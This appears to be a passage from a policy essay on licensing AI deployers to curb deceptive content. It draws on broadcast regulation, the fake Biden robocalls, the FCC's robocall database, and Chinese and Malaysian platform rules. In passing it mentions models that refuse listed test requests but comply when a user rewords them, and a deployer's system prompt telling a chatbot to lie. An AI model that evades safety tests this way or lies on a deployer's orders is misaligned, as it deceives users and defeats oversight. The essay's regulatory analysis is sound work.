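Ofcom revoked both broadcasters' licenses because of who controlled the company, who paid for it and whether it was able to follow the rules, not because it had proved that a program was false. Similarly, the FCC has rarely revoked licenses, and mostly for misconduct such as lying to the agency. Ofcom's 2025 finding that a BBC documentary was materially misleading could not have taken the BBC off the air, because the BBC's right to broadcast comes from its royal charter.

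AI licensing could take the same approach. Revocation would be a believable threat against a company that falsified its audit records or hid who controlled it, because a regulator can prove such things and few people would defend them. It would not be a believable punishment for a single deceptive output.

### Finding deception in private output

Everyone who tunes in to a broadcast receives the same signal, and anyone can record it and send the recording to the regulator. Ofcom received 960 complaints about RT between February 22, 2022 and the day it revoked the channel's licenses, less than four weeks later.

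A chatbot's answer usually reaches one person. The same question may get a different answer the next time, so a regulator cannot check a complaint by repeating the question. The person who received a false answer may never learn that it was false, and the only complete record may be on the company's servers. In this respect the phone-in contests are a better guide to AI than the hoaxes, because the deception happened out of the audience's sight.

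Fabricated images and videos are easier to catch once someone posts them publicly, but the regulator still has to trace them to the tool that made them. Provenance marks are supposed to solve this. Some are metadata stored in the file, which can be lost when someone takes a screenshot or a platform converts the file. Others are watermarks, changes to the picture or sound that people do not notice. Watermarks tend to last longer, but editing can damage them.

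A viewer gets a warning only if the tool adds a mark, the mark survives, and the platform reads it and displays a label. Suppose, again with invented figures, that tools mark 90 percent of AI videos, that half of the marks survive uploading, and that platforms label half of the videos with surviving marks. Viewers would then see a label on 22.5 percent of AI videos. Making every tool add marks would raise this to only 25 percent, while making platforms label every video with a surviving mark would double it to 45 percent. Under these assumptions, a duty on distributors would get far more videos labeled than stricter enforcement against the makers of the tools.

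Detectors are programs that estimate from the content alone whether a machine made it, so they do not depend on marks. Like marks, however, they can show that content is artificial but not that it is deceptive.

### Why safeguards are easier to police than single outputs

Suppose a deployer's system produces a billion outputs a month, of which 1 in 100,000 is deceptive (these figures are also invented). It would then produce 10,000 deceptive items a month, even though 99.999 percent of its output is harmless.

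If one output in 100,000 is deceptive, a regulator that inspected 100,000 at random would expect to find one deceptive item and would have a 37 percent chance of finding none. It would also have to read 100,000 private exchanges, nearly all of them innocent. Software could do the reading instead, but even a program that caught 99 percent of deceptive outputs and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the others would produce mostly false alarms. Among a billion outputs, it would flag 9,900 deceptive items and about 10 million harmless ones, so only about 1 flag in 1,000 would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless output in 100,000.

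A penalty that suits a single hoax is also too severe when applied to each of thousands of deceptive items. If a company had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing its license for each item, and distributed 10,000 of them a month, it would have a 63 percent chance of losing the license in the first month, even if its safeguards were better than any competitor's. No regulator would apply such a rule as written, and companies would soon learn to ignore it.

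Fines for each item are less drastic, but they take a lot of work. Suppose the regulator can prove ten cases a year and fines the company $25,000 for each, or $250,000 in all. If the company saves $500,000 a year by doing without proper safeguards, paying the fines is cheaper. Now suppose the license requires those safeguards, a yearly audit has a 9 in 10 chance of finding them missing, and the fine is $1 million. The expected penalty is then $900,000, and the regulator has to win one case instead of ten.

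Ofcom's 2008 license condition offers a model for the wording. It requires "reasonable skill and care" in handling viewers' calls and messages. Ofcom's *Objectives and requirements for systems of third-party verification* (2008) says that every television license it issues obliges the holder to verify how it handles premium-rate calls. A similar condition could require an AI deployer to test its system against a list of deceptive requests, such as a fake evacuation order or a cloned voice asking for money, act on complaints within a set time, keep records, and let an independent auditor check all of this. The regulator could send its own test requests without warning, and it would not need to prove that any particular person had been deceived.

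Such a duty would let some deception through. If the required safeguards stopped half of the deceptive items in the invented case, a company that fully obeyed its license would still send out 5,000 a month, and one of them might be a convincing report of a chemical explosion. Companies would also tune their systems to the tests. A model that refuses every request on a published list may comply when a user rewords one, so the regulator would have to keep some tests secret and change them often. Auditors have a conflict of interest because the companies they examine pay them, and ITV's experience shows that staff can ignore a check that exists on paper.

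The duty would be least useful against a deployer that meant to deceive, which could pass an audit of its safeguards and still write a system prompt telling its chatbot to lie about a product. A license would therefore need a separate rule against knowing deception by the company, with heavier fines. The main evidence would be the company's own records. ITV's regional contests went unpunished because such records did not exist, so an AI license should treat missing records as a violation, with a fine large enough that no company would benefit from losing them.

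## Choosing which company should hold the license

Whoever drafts an AI license has to decide which company must run the tests, keep the records and pay the auditors. The candidates are the developer that trains a model, the deployer that offers it to users, and the distributors (social platforms, app stores and phone carriers). The closest American case so far is a deceptive AI recording sent by telephone in 2024. The recording passed through several companies, and the FCC fined the company least able to hear it.

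### The fake Biden calls

On the evening of Sunday, January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there got a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told Democrats to save their vote for November and said voting on Tuesday would only help elect Donald Trump. People can vote in both elections. The caller ID showed the cell phone number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden.

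The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) traces the calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant. On the Friday before the calls, he asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, for a robocall on Sunday night. On Saturday morning he emailed an acquaintance a script that included the word "malarkey" because he considered it Biden's catchphrase. The acquaintance put the script into ElevenLabs' online voice generator and sent back two versions a little over an hour later. Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150. For the caller ID, Kramer chose a local number from federal campaign finance records because people are more likely to answer one.

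Voice Broadcasting sent the calls through the equipment of Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership. Life passed them to phone carriers, including Lingo Telecom, which put some of them on the public network. By 7:12 p.m. on Sunday, Voice Broadcasting had made 9,581 calls.

The voice generator received the whole script. Voice Broadcasting had the finished recording a day ahead, and on Sunday Kramer told the company which number to display. With his permission, it added a sentence telling people to call that number to stop further calls. Lingo, the carrier, was in the worst position to notice anything wrong, because a carrier normally sees where a call comes from and what number it displays but does not hear the message.

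### What the penalties achieved

On February 8, 2024, 18 days after the calls, the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the main federal law on robocalls. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that calls with AI voices remain legal under the same restrictions as other recorded calls, chiefly that the caller needs the person's consent beforehand. This corrects the headline of the FCC (2024) press release, which was that the agency had made such voices in robocalls illegal. The ruling therefore gives the FCC a bright-line rule that doesn't depend on whether a call is truthful, so even an honest AI call breaks it if the person never agreed to be called.

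The ruling also became easier to challenge in June 2025, when the Supreme Court let trial courts reconsider the FCC's interpretations of the Act. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025), defendants may now dispute whether a generated copy of a real person's voice is "artificial."

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, or about $626 a call, under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act. The act forbids displaying false caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value, regardless of what the caller says. The cloned voice mattered only as possible evidence of intent. As with WSKQ's prank call, the agency punished a deception with a rule written for another purpose.

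Kramer has refused to pay the FCC's fine. He confirmed receiving the agency's notice but never answered the charges. New Hampshire also prosecuted him, and a jury acquitted him on all charges in June 2025 although he had admitted creating the calls, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan civic group, and three voters sued Kramer in federal court. He never appeared, and in November 2025 the court entered a default judgment against him. According to the League, the judgment covered the Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two state laws on political messages, and permanently barred him from making similar calls. The court awarded the three voters $22,500. Kramer told a reporter that he would not pay that either and called the lawsuit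 a publicity stunt, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

Kramer may never have to pay the FCC. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the agency's system of fines 8 to 1 because its orders to pay do not bind anyone. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that a person who receives one can do nothing. The Justice Department then has five years to sue and must prove the case from the beginning to a jury. Until a court orders payment, the FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against that person in its other proceedings. For Kramer, the five years run out in September 2029. The Congressional Research Service thinks more companies may now refuse to pay, though a trial is expensive and few want to defy their main regulator.

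Lingo carried Kramer's calls. Under a system known as STIR/SHAKEN, carriers attach digital signatures to calls to vouch for the caller ID. The FCC concluded that Lingo had wrongly vouched for Kramer's calls because it had not checked its customer properly, and proposed a $2 million fine. Lingo objected that the agency was applying new rules retroactively, according to Fortune (2024). Commissioner Nathan Simington voted for the proposal but had some sympathy for the company. CyberScoop quotes his view that Lingo "probably complied with industry standards", because the FCC had never set formal ones. Lingo settled for $1 million and a compliance plan, according to the consent decree published by the FCC (2024).

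Voice Broadcasting and Life settled the voters' lawsuit. They acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters", according to the League of Women Voters, and agreed to a plan for keeping similar calls off their systems.

All three companies accepted new obligations, while Kramer, who planned the deception, ignored every order against him. The companies need the phone network to stay in business and could not sustain years of conflict with its regulator, whereas Kramer needed the network for one evening. His case supports licensing a company in the chain rather than the person who wants to deceive, but it does not show that the carrier is the right company.

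### The carrier database

The FCC can fine a carrier, and it can also have the carrier's calls blocked. Every company that carries voice calls must file in the Robocall Mitigation Database, a public list the FCC has run since April 2021. Each company has to identify itself, state whether it has adopted the caller ID signatures, and describe how it keeps illegal robocalls off its network. Carriers may accept calls directly only from companies on the list. If the FCC removes a company, other carriers must refuse all its calls except emergency ones, and the agency does not have to collect any money or win a trial. The list now contains over 11,000 filings, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026).

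The FCC can remove a carrier for an ordinary deficiency after notifying it and then giving it 14 days to correct the filing or explain itself. If a filing is so poor that the FCC considers the violation willful, it can remove the carrier 10 days after a single notice. By contrast, the FCC would need an evidentiary hearing to revoke a broadcasting license.

The agency rarely used this power at first, then used it on a large scale. In December 2024 it ordered 2,411 carriers to correct their filings or explain why they should stay on the list. On August 6, 2025 it removed 185 carriers, each of which had appeared in at least one traceback, an industry procedure for following an illegal call from carrier to carrier back to its source. It removed 1,203 more on August 25, a step the FCC (2025) described as "effectively disconnecting them" from the US phone network. On September 2, 2026 the FCC (2026)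 cut off another 14 and gave other carriers two days to start blocking them.

Most of these companies lost their connection over paperwork. Some had uploaded an unrelated document, in one case a tax form, instead of a plan against robocalls. One had filed a stranger's personal information. Others had ignored requests to trace suspected illegal calls. The FCC did not have to prove that any of them knew it was carrying a fraudulent call, or that anyone had believed one. In 2023 it declined to make liability depend on whether a carrier "knew or should have known" that a call was illegal, because it considered that standard unrealistic, but it is now asking whether to reconsider.

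A removed carrier needs the consent of two FCC bureaus to return, but its owners can try to come back under another name. According to the FCC, One Owl Telecom shared staff, internet addresses and customers with two companies that had already received cease-and-desist letters. The FCC also suspects that some people file for companies that don't yet operate, so that a carrier can resume business under the spare name if it is removed.

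In July 2026 the FCC proposed ways to stop this that would turn the database into something close to a licensing system. At present a carrier gets in by filing. Under the proposal, a filing would count only after the FCC had accepted and published it. The FCC also asked for comments on letting each filing expire after a year, barring individual owners and managers from the database, and requiring a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay that the FCC could draw on for fines. Together, these changes would let the FCC refuse entry and make penalties harder to escape under a new company name.

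Any effect on the number of robocalls is hard to find. YouMail, a call-blocking company, estimates that Americans received 52.8 billion robocalls in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall Volume Shows Little Sign of Decreasing*. Volume fell to its lowest level in several years in October 2025, two months after the mass removals, but rose again in November and December. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) put volume in 2026 about 13 percent below the year before. But in July Americans received 4.35 billion robocalls, the most in a year and about as many as in July 2025, before the removals, according to ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026).

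These totals are a rough measure because they include payment reminders and other legitimate calls. Telemarketing and suspected scam calls made up 49 percent of the July 2026 total. Illegal callers could also have moved to carriers that were still on the list. The FCC has asked for advice on how to separate the effects of its new proposals from those of its other measures. So far the removals show that a regulator can cut off more than a thousand companies in a month, but not that this reduces deception.

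### Comparing the five candidates

Broadcast licensing worked best when the regulator could stop unlicensed operators, there were few licensees, a license was worth more than what its holder could gain from deception, and licensees controlled what they broadcast. None of the five candidates meets all four conditions.

| Possible licensee | How many there are | What it can see and stop | What it would lose |
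|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | A handful of leading companies, many smaller ones | Requests on its own servers, but nothing once others run a downloaded copy | Most or all of its business |
| Deployer | Very many, since anyone can build a product on another company's model | What users ask for and what its product generates | The product, though a small company can start again under a new name |
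| Social platform | A few very large ones | Posts, once users have uploaded them | An enormous advertising business |
| App store | Two dominate smartphones | Which apps it offers, but not what they generate | Commissions on app sales |
| Phone carrier | Over 11,000 filings in the FCC's database | Calling patterns and caller ID, but not usually the message | Its connection to other carriers |

Licensing only the leading developers would give the regulator few companies to oversee, but people can make deceptive content without a leading model. Kramer needed less than a minute of audio in one voice, and he got it for $150. A license required only of developers above a certain level of computing power or revenue could miss voice generators entirely. The developer is also the company furthest from the deception when another company offers its model to the public. Withdrawing the developer's license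 could shut down thousands of products that depend on its model, so a regulator would hesitate to do it over one deceptive recording.

Platforms look better because a large one can remove a video or warn viewers about it, but it would have trouble telling which videos are deceptive, since it played no part in making them. Revoking the license of a platform with hundreds of millions of users would silence all of them because of what a few had posted, so the platform could assume that the regulator would not do it. A duty to read and display provenance marks, backed by fines, would suit platforms better than a license.

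App stores are the easiest companies to identify, but they do not see what an installed app generates. Apple or Google could still refuse any voice generator that lacked a license, as carriers must refuse calls from companies outside the FCC's database. This would not have stopped Kramer's acquaintance, because he used a website.

The carrier database depends on each carrier knowing which company handed it each call directly. Most AI distribution has no equivalent. A video file reaches a platform from a user, often with no reliable sign of which tool made it. Platforms would therefore find it hard to obey a rule against accepting output from unlicensed generators, while app stores could easily obey a rule against offering unlicensed apps.

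Phone carriers would be poor holders of an AI license because there are many of them, they don't normally hear the messages they carry, and they handle only deception by phone. Their existing duty to know their customers is more useful than a license would be. If Lingo had asked who was entitled to use the number on Kramer's calls, it could have stopped the calls without knowing that the voice was fake.

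That leaves the deployer, the closest AI equivalent of the station that had the prank call on tape. A company that runs a voice generator sees what each customer types and can refuse to clone a candidate's voice without proof of consent. The main objection is that there are too many deployers to license. A legislature could address this by requiring licenses only from companies above a certain size that offer realistic cloned voices, images or video. California's labeling law already has a similar limit.

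Deceivers can get around a size limit by moving to smaller tools, but the limit would still remove the easiest choice for someone like Kramer, who wanted a recording within a day. App stores could then keep unlicensed products off most phones, and customer checks at companies like Voice Broadcasting and Lingo would catch some of the recordings that got through. The license would be only one of several controls, and evidence from telephone regulation gives little reason to expect a large fall in deception.

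### Proposals to license AI companies

Most American proposals would license AI developers instead of distributors. On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that a new agency should license the development of AI above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licenses. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a legislative framework. Under it, an independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report incidents. Congress has not enacted an AI licensing law.

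These proposals were mainly about dangerous capabilities, so it made sense to license the developer. A regulator worried that a model could help someone build a weapon wants to examine the model before anyone can use it. Deception usually depends on how a model is used. The same voice generator can read an audiobook or impersonate a president, and a regulator who inspected it once before release would learn little about which one a customer will ask for. A license meant to control deception therefore needs to impose continuing duties on the company that serves those customers.

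The best argument for licensing, in either case, is that punishment can come too late or not at all. Kramer arranged his calls in about two days, and the primary was two days later. The FCC proposed its fine four months after the vote. A rule that required the voice generator's maker to block the request could have prevented the recording, and the threat of losing a license would have given the company a strong reason to comply. An ordinary law with large fines could impose the same duty, but a company might ignore a fine like the FCC's and wait to see whether the government sues.

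In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, four commonly proposed systems for regulating AI, could work. They were skeptical of all four, arguing that proposals often fail to match the harm they are meant to address and that the goals behind them can conflict.

Licensing would require a dedicated agency and either clear criteria for who qualifies or standards for evaluating a model before release, all of which would take months or years to establish. Stanford HAI's summary, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that at worst licensing could undermine public safety. It could burden companies with fewer resources the most, hinder useful safety research, and concentrate market power in a few rich companies. The summary notes that many of these concerns also apply to the other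 three systems.

The carrier database helps test these objections. Congress ordered stronger action against robocalls in 2019, and the database opened in April 2021, so an existing agency needed more than a year to set up a list that originally admitted any carrier that filed. Creating an agency that could judge AI models would take longer. But the more than 11,000 filings suggest that small companies can cope when they must provide identification and a written plan. A narrow license for voice and video generators would need standards for a few recognizable failures, such as cloning a voice without consent, rather than a general theory of when a model is safe.

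The objection about large incumbents is harder to answer, as the FCC's proposal shows. The letter of credit is supposed to keep out shell companies, which have nothing to lose, but the agency asked whether it should waive the requirement for carriers that have operated for three years. A waiver would exempt established companies from a cost that every newcomer had to bear. An AI startup could face the same disadvantage if it needed a bond, an outside audit and a lawyer before it had any customers. Graduated fees and simpler audits for small deployers would help, although deceivers could also take advantage of each exemption.

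The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* warns governments against adopting rules before they understand the problem. This is a somewhat persuasive objection to licensing all advanced AI, but a less persuasive one to licensing voice cloning, where the harm is already familiar.

Federal policy has since turned against licensing. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order creating a voluntary arrangement for leading AI companies to share models with federal evaluators. Koonin writes in a Hoover Institution paper that the order explicitly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or approval before release. The president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. Koonin adds that the administration urged Congress in March 2026 to set one national standard.

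### State laws that require no permission

Several states have regulated the largest developers without requiring them to seek approval. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a framework for managing serious risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and registration is already open. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

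New York's system is registration backed by fines. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to be covered. A company might still obey to protect its reputation, or because a court could hold it to a promise it has published.

These laws are a poor model for controlling deceptive content because they were designed for catastrophes. A voice-cloning company could fall well below the revenue threshold, and the laws would not require developers to report a campaign of 9,581 fake calls to voters. But they have established a list of companies with a responsible person at each and, in Illinois, a yearly audit, both of which a license for deployers would need.

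## What happened where AI services and platforms already need permission

China requires AI deployers to get approval before they launch, which no American state has tried. Under rules issued in July 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public must undergo a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Elsewhere in Asia, Malaysia licenses large social platforms, and Indonesia and Nepal have blocked services that broke their rules. India instead threatened platforms' legal immunity. These systems are new, and most of the published evidence about them comes from the governments that run them.

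### China's approval before launch

Scholars have disagreed about whether the Chinese filing is a registration or a license. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, quotes one expert on each side. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only have to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that officials treat the process as a license, because they withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with the model.

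Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process described it to Bit Wise in 2024, and their account supports Sheehan. The company creates test accounts so that officials, or possibly contractors working for them, can question the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds. It also hands over its list of blocked keywords and the questions it uses in its own testing. One lawyer said a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust its model and reapply. But it cannot launch in the meantime, so the filing works as a license even though Chinese law does not call it one.

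The government publishes only the successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many services it has kept off the market. The news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models and that about 45 percent had completed the filing. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305, and some of those may never have applied.

The Cyberspace Administration of China had approved 190 models by August 2024 and 1,245 services by October 31, 2026, according to its latest notice of approved services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). It added 133 in September and October, or about two a day. An agency can evidently process many applications, but nobody has published evidence of how thoroughly the regulator tests each one. The Oxford China Policy Lab, a research group, says provincial offices differ in rigor.

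China also addresses the problem that deployers are too numerous to license. A company that builds an app on a model that has already passed the full process only has to register the app with its local office. By the end of October, companies had registered 955 apps this way. Each app must display the name of its model and the filing number so that users and app stores can look them up. An American license for voice generators could use the same two levels, with full review for the company that runs the generator and simple registration for the products built on it.

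In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against companies that had skipped the filing, left out labels, filtered content poorly or planted misleading material for AI models to learn from. By early July, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, according to Xinhua's report on the first phase, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). A similar campaign in 2025 had dealt with just over 3,500 in its first months, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The fourfold rise could reflect more rule-breaking, more AI products or closer checks by officials.

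Huawei's app store added a check for filings and labels to its review of AI apps, and this change is easier to attribute to the filing requirement.

### China's labeling rules in practice

Since September 1, 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content. Companies whose tools generate images, video or text must always put a hidden label in the file's metadata, and add a visible one if the content could confuse the public. Users must declare any AI content they post, and platforms must give them a way to do so. Platforms must also check for the hidden label and mark anything their own software flags as possibly AI-generated.

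*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (OCPL 2026), the Oxford China Policy Lab's study of the first ten months, found that companies complied in ways that suited their business. A provider may omit the visible label at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility for labeling and the provider keeps a log for at least six months. Dreamina, an image and video generator from TikTok's owner ByteDance, turned this exception into a paid feature by omitting the watermark only for subscribers.

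On April 28, 2026, the CAC announced penalties over labeling against three ByteDance products, including Dreamina under its Chinese name, Jimeng AI. According to Reuters, the regulator summoned and warned those responsible, ordered corrections and imposed unspecified penalties. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) adds that the CAC punished individuals. OCPL was still describing Dreamina's paid option two months later. In November 2025 the CAC had some mobile apps removed from app stores for missing labels, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*. The CAC can close almost any service in the country, but it chose a milder punishment for one of China's largest technology companies.

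In May 2026 the CAC tightened its rules for short videos by ordering every platform to require a label before a user can publish one, MLex (2026) reported. The six kinds of label include AI-generated and fictional content, and platforms had until the end of the month to add the requirement. In about two months, platforms corrected or added labels more than 1.275 million times, removed over 241,000 videos and penalized more than 21,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026).

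The corrections are the best official evidence that the threat changed platforms' behavior, and it did so within weeks. The removals are less informative. Yicai Global (2026) reported more than 520,000 removals from January to mid-May, or about 120,000 a month, and the monthly rate after labeling became compulsory was about the same. Neither figure shows how many unlabeled videos stayed up.

The largest official numbers are even harder to interpret. According to MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026), Beijing's regulator reported in September 2026 that 68 companies had adopted both visible and hidden labels. Their tools had labeled 597 billion items when generating them, and platforms had labeled more than 800 million during distribution, or about one for every 750 labeled at the source. Much of the difference may be output that was never posted,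 but some could be content that lost its hidden label on the way to a platform, and the totals don't show how much of the difference each explains.

Independent checks suggest that many labels get lost. A ChinaTalk researcher found many unlabeled AI videos on Rednote, a large social platform, in February 2026. OCPL also reports finding them there and on WeChat in early June, after another campaign had begun. Neither check used a random sample, so they show that the problem persisted but not how common it was. Hidden labels are as easy to lose as any other metadata, and sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to remove the visible ones. Detection software does not make up for this. OCPL cites a test in which commercial detectors scored 91 percent on images that were entirely AI-generated, but 55 percent when AI had edited only part of a real photograph.

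The campaigns are also small next to the volume of uploads. One campaign cleared 960,000 items in two months, only some of them unlabeled AI content. People upload more than 130 million videos a day to the Chinese internet. OCPL concludes that regulators tolerate some noncompliance and use repeated campaigns to remind companies that they are watching.

Nobody has measured what share of AI videos in China carry a label, which is the number a designer would most want. Platforms that need no AI license offer a rough comparison. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kuipers of videos that their creators had tagged as AI with a hashtag. The platform's own label appeared on 52 percent of those on YouTube Shorts and 38 percent of those on TikTok. Repeating the study on Rednote and on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, could show whether the Chinese system does better.

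Some platforms also had their own reasons to act. Rednote handled over a million cases of AI misconduct from January to April 2026, including more than 800,000 accounts run by software and nearly 150,000 fake posts. OCPL thinks Rednote went well beyond what the state required because it sells itself as a place to meet real people. A platform that earned its money from traffic volume would probably have done less.

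The rules cause problems for people who do not use AI. Writers on Rednote and Weibo complain that platforms have flagged their own work as machine-made. Digital artists have had so much trouble with the "may contain AI" label that some livestream themselves drawing. False accusations also give honest users a reason to learn how to avoid detection.

### Deception and political speech in the Chinese system

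The Chinese government uses the same filing, campaigns and penalties to control political speech. The 2023 rules require that chatbots' output reflect "core socialist values", and the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed all expected regulators' tests to focus on content. When a company has to show its list of blocked keywords, it reveals which subjects its model will avoid as well as which frauds it will refuse.

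The CAC's campaigns also mix action against deception with action against content it objects to for other reasons. In February 2026 it announced that it would target AI misuse, misinformation and the "malicious incitement of negative sentiments" over the Spring Festival holiday (Jiang, 2026, *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*). At about the same time it reported penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabeled AI content (TechNode, 2026, *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content*). In June it penalized accounts for AI-made false reports about the military, saying that the reports had misled the public and damaged the military's image (Jiang, 2026, *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information*). The complaint about the military's image would apply just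 as well to a true report.

The totals from the second phase of the 2026 campaign cover more than deceptive content. By early September officials had removed more than 5.61 million items, penalized over 49,000 accounts and acted against more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Science and Technology Daily's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). The notice gives examples of seven kinds of violation. Three are plainly deceptive: invented disasters and rescues, impersonation with swapped faces and voices, and software that runs fake accounts. The others are AI parodies of classic novels, violent or vulgar images, content that harms children, and chatbots with obscene profiles. The notice does not break down the 5.61 million items by kind.

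The CAC uses even the video labels to police more than deception. Some accounts that it punished in July had staged an appeal for donations to a gravely ill child, which could cheat viewers out of money. Others had acted out quarrels between wives and mothers-in-law. These unlabeled dramas may well have fooled someone, but the CAC objected that they inflamed "social anxiety".

The figures from a November 2026 operation come closest to a count of deception alone. Zhang (2026), in *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题*, reports that platforms removed more than 47,000 items and acted against 3,961 accounts for using AI to impersonate public figures. Some accounts used cloned voices to sell goods, and others spread false stories that a celebrity had Alzheimer's disease. The labeling rules had been in force for 14 months by then and had not stopped this kind of fraud, though it might have been more common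 without them.

Another country could copy the filing numbers, hidden labels, app-store checks and compulsory declarations without the censorship, since none of them requires an official to decide which opinions are acceptable. The pre-launch test is harder to separate from censorship, because whoever writes the questions also decides what counts as a good answer.

### Malaysia's license for large platforms

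Malaysia tried a narrower license, aimed at distributors. Since January 1, 2025, any social media or messaging service with at least eight million users in the country has needed one. Fortune (2025) reported that the government wanted the license to fight scams, bullying and sexual offenses. The threshold limited the requirement to a short, publicly known list of services.

ByteDance and Tencent, the owners of TikTok and WeChat, had licenses on the first day. Telegram received one on January 2, when Meta was finishing its paperwork, according to The Malketeer's *Malaysia's Digital Regulation Milestone Revs Up As Telegram Secures Operating Licence*. Google and X had not applied. Google questioned how the rules classified YouTube's video sharing, and X said it had fewer than eight million Malaysian users, a claim the regulator began to check, according to The Star's *Elon Musk’s X, Google yet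 to apply* (2025).

Newswav reported that the year ended with the same three licensees. Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and YouTube had operated for twelve months without the license that the law required. Wong (2025) wrote that Meta had also continued to allow scam advertisements that misused the identities of Malaysian public figures.

The penalties help explain this. A company convicted of operating without a license faced a fine of 1,000 ringgit (about $220) for each further day, on top of its other penalties, according to CMS's *New mandatory licensing requirements for application service providers in Malaysia*. That comes to 365,000 ringgit a year. Wong cites a report that Meta made more than 70 billion ringgit from scam advertisements in 2024, a figure that must be worldwide. The government did not block Meta's services, which would have hurt the company far more but would also have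 cut millions of Malaysians off from WhatsApp.

Malaysia instead changed how the law worked. On December 15, 2025, the regulator announced that every service above the threshold of 8 million users would count as licensed from January 1, 2026, according to Bernama's *Messaging, Social Media Platforms With 8 Million Users Deemed Licensed From 2026*. The companies do not apply, pay a fee or renew, and the status lasts until the government revokes it, according to Malay Mail (2026). The communications minister named Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube, Telegram and TikTok as licensees, according to The Star's *Major social media, messaging platforms now deemed licensed in Malaysia* (2026).

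This immediately brought Meta and Google under the rules, which the threat of a fine had failed to do for a year. Licensed platforms also have duties under a new Online Safety Act, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners in *Online safety in Malaysia*, so a company can no longer avoid those duties by not applying for a license. But the government gave up its power to refuse a license or negotiate its terms at the start. It can still revoke a license, though that threat is no more credible than it was in 2025. Wong doubted that the change would make platforms answer for scams, and nobody has yet published figures that would settle the question.

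### The Grok blocks

X was not on the minister's list, but within days it had a more serious problem in Malaysia and Indonesia, because people were using Grok, its built-in chatbot, to make sexualized fake images of real people without their consent. On January 10, 2026, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, citing a "serious violation of human rights and dignity" (Nangoy, *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*, 2026). Malaysia followed almost at once (Michigan Public, *Malaysia, Indonesia become first to block Musk's Grok over AI deepfakes*, 2026).

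Both countries blocked Grok, which had no AI license to withdraw. Deception was not the main harm, because a fake nude humiliates its victim even if every viewer knows it is fake. Even so, the blocks are the clearest recent test of what a company does when a government shuts off its AI product.

X Corp responded within three weeks. On February 1 Indonesia's communications ministry said it would restore access to Grok "on a conditional basis and under strict supervision", according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). X had sent the ministry a letter listing the steps it had taken, which MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026) summarizes as stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal policies and procedures for handling incidents. A ministry official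 said the government could review the arrangement at any time, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*. Malaysia had lifted its own block in late January.

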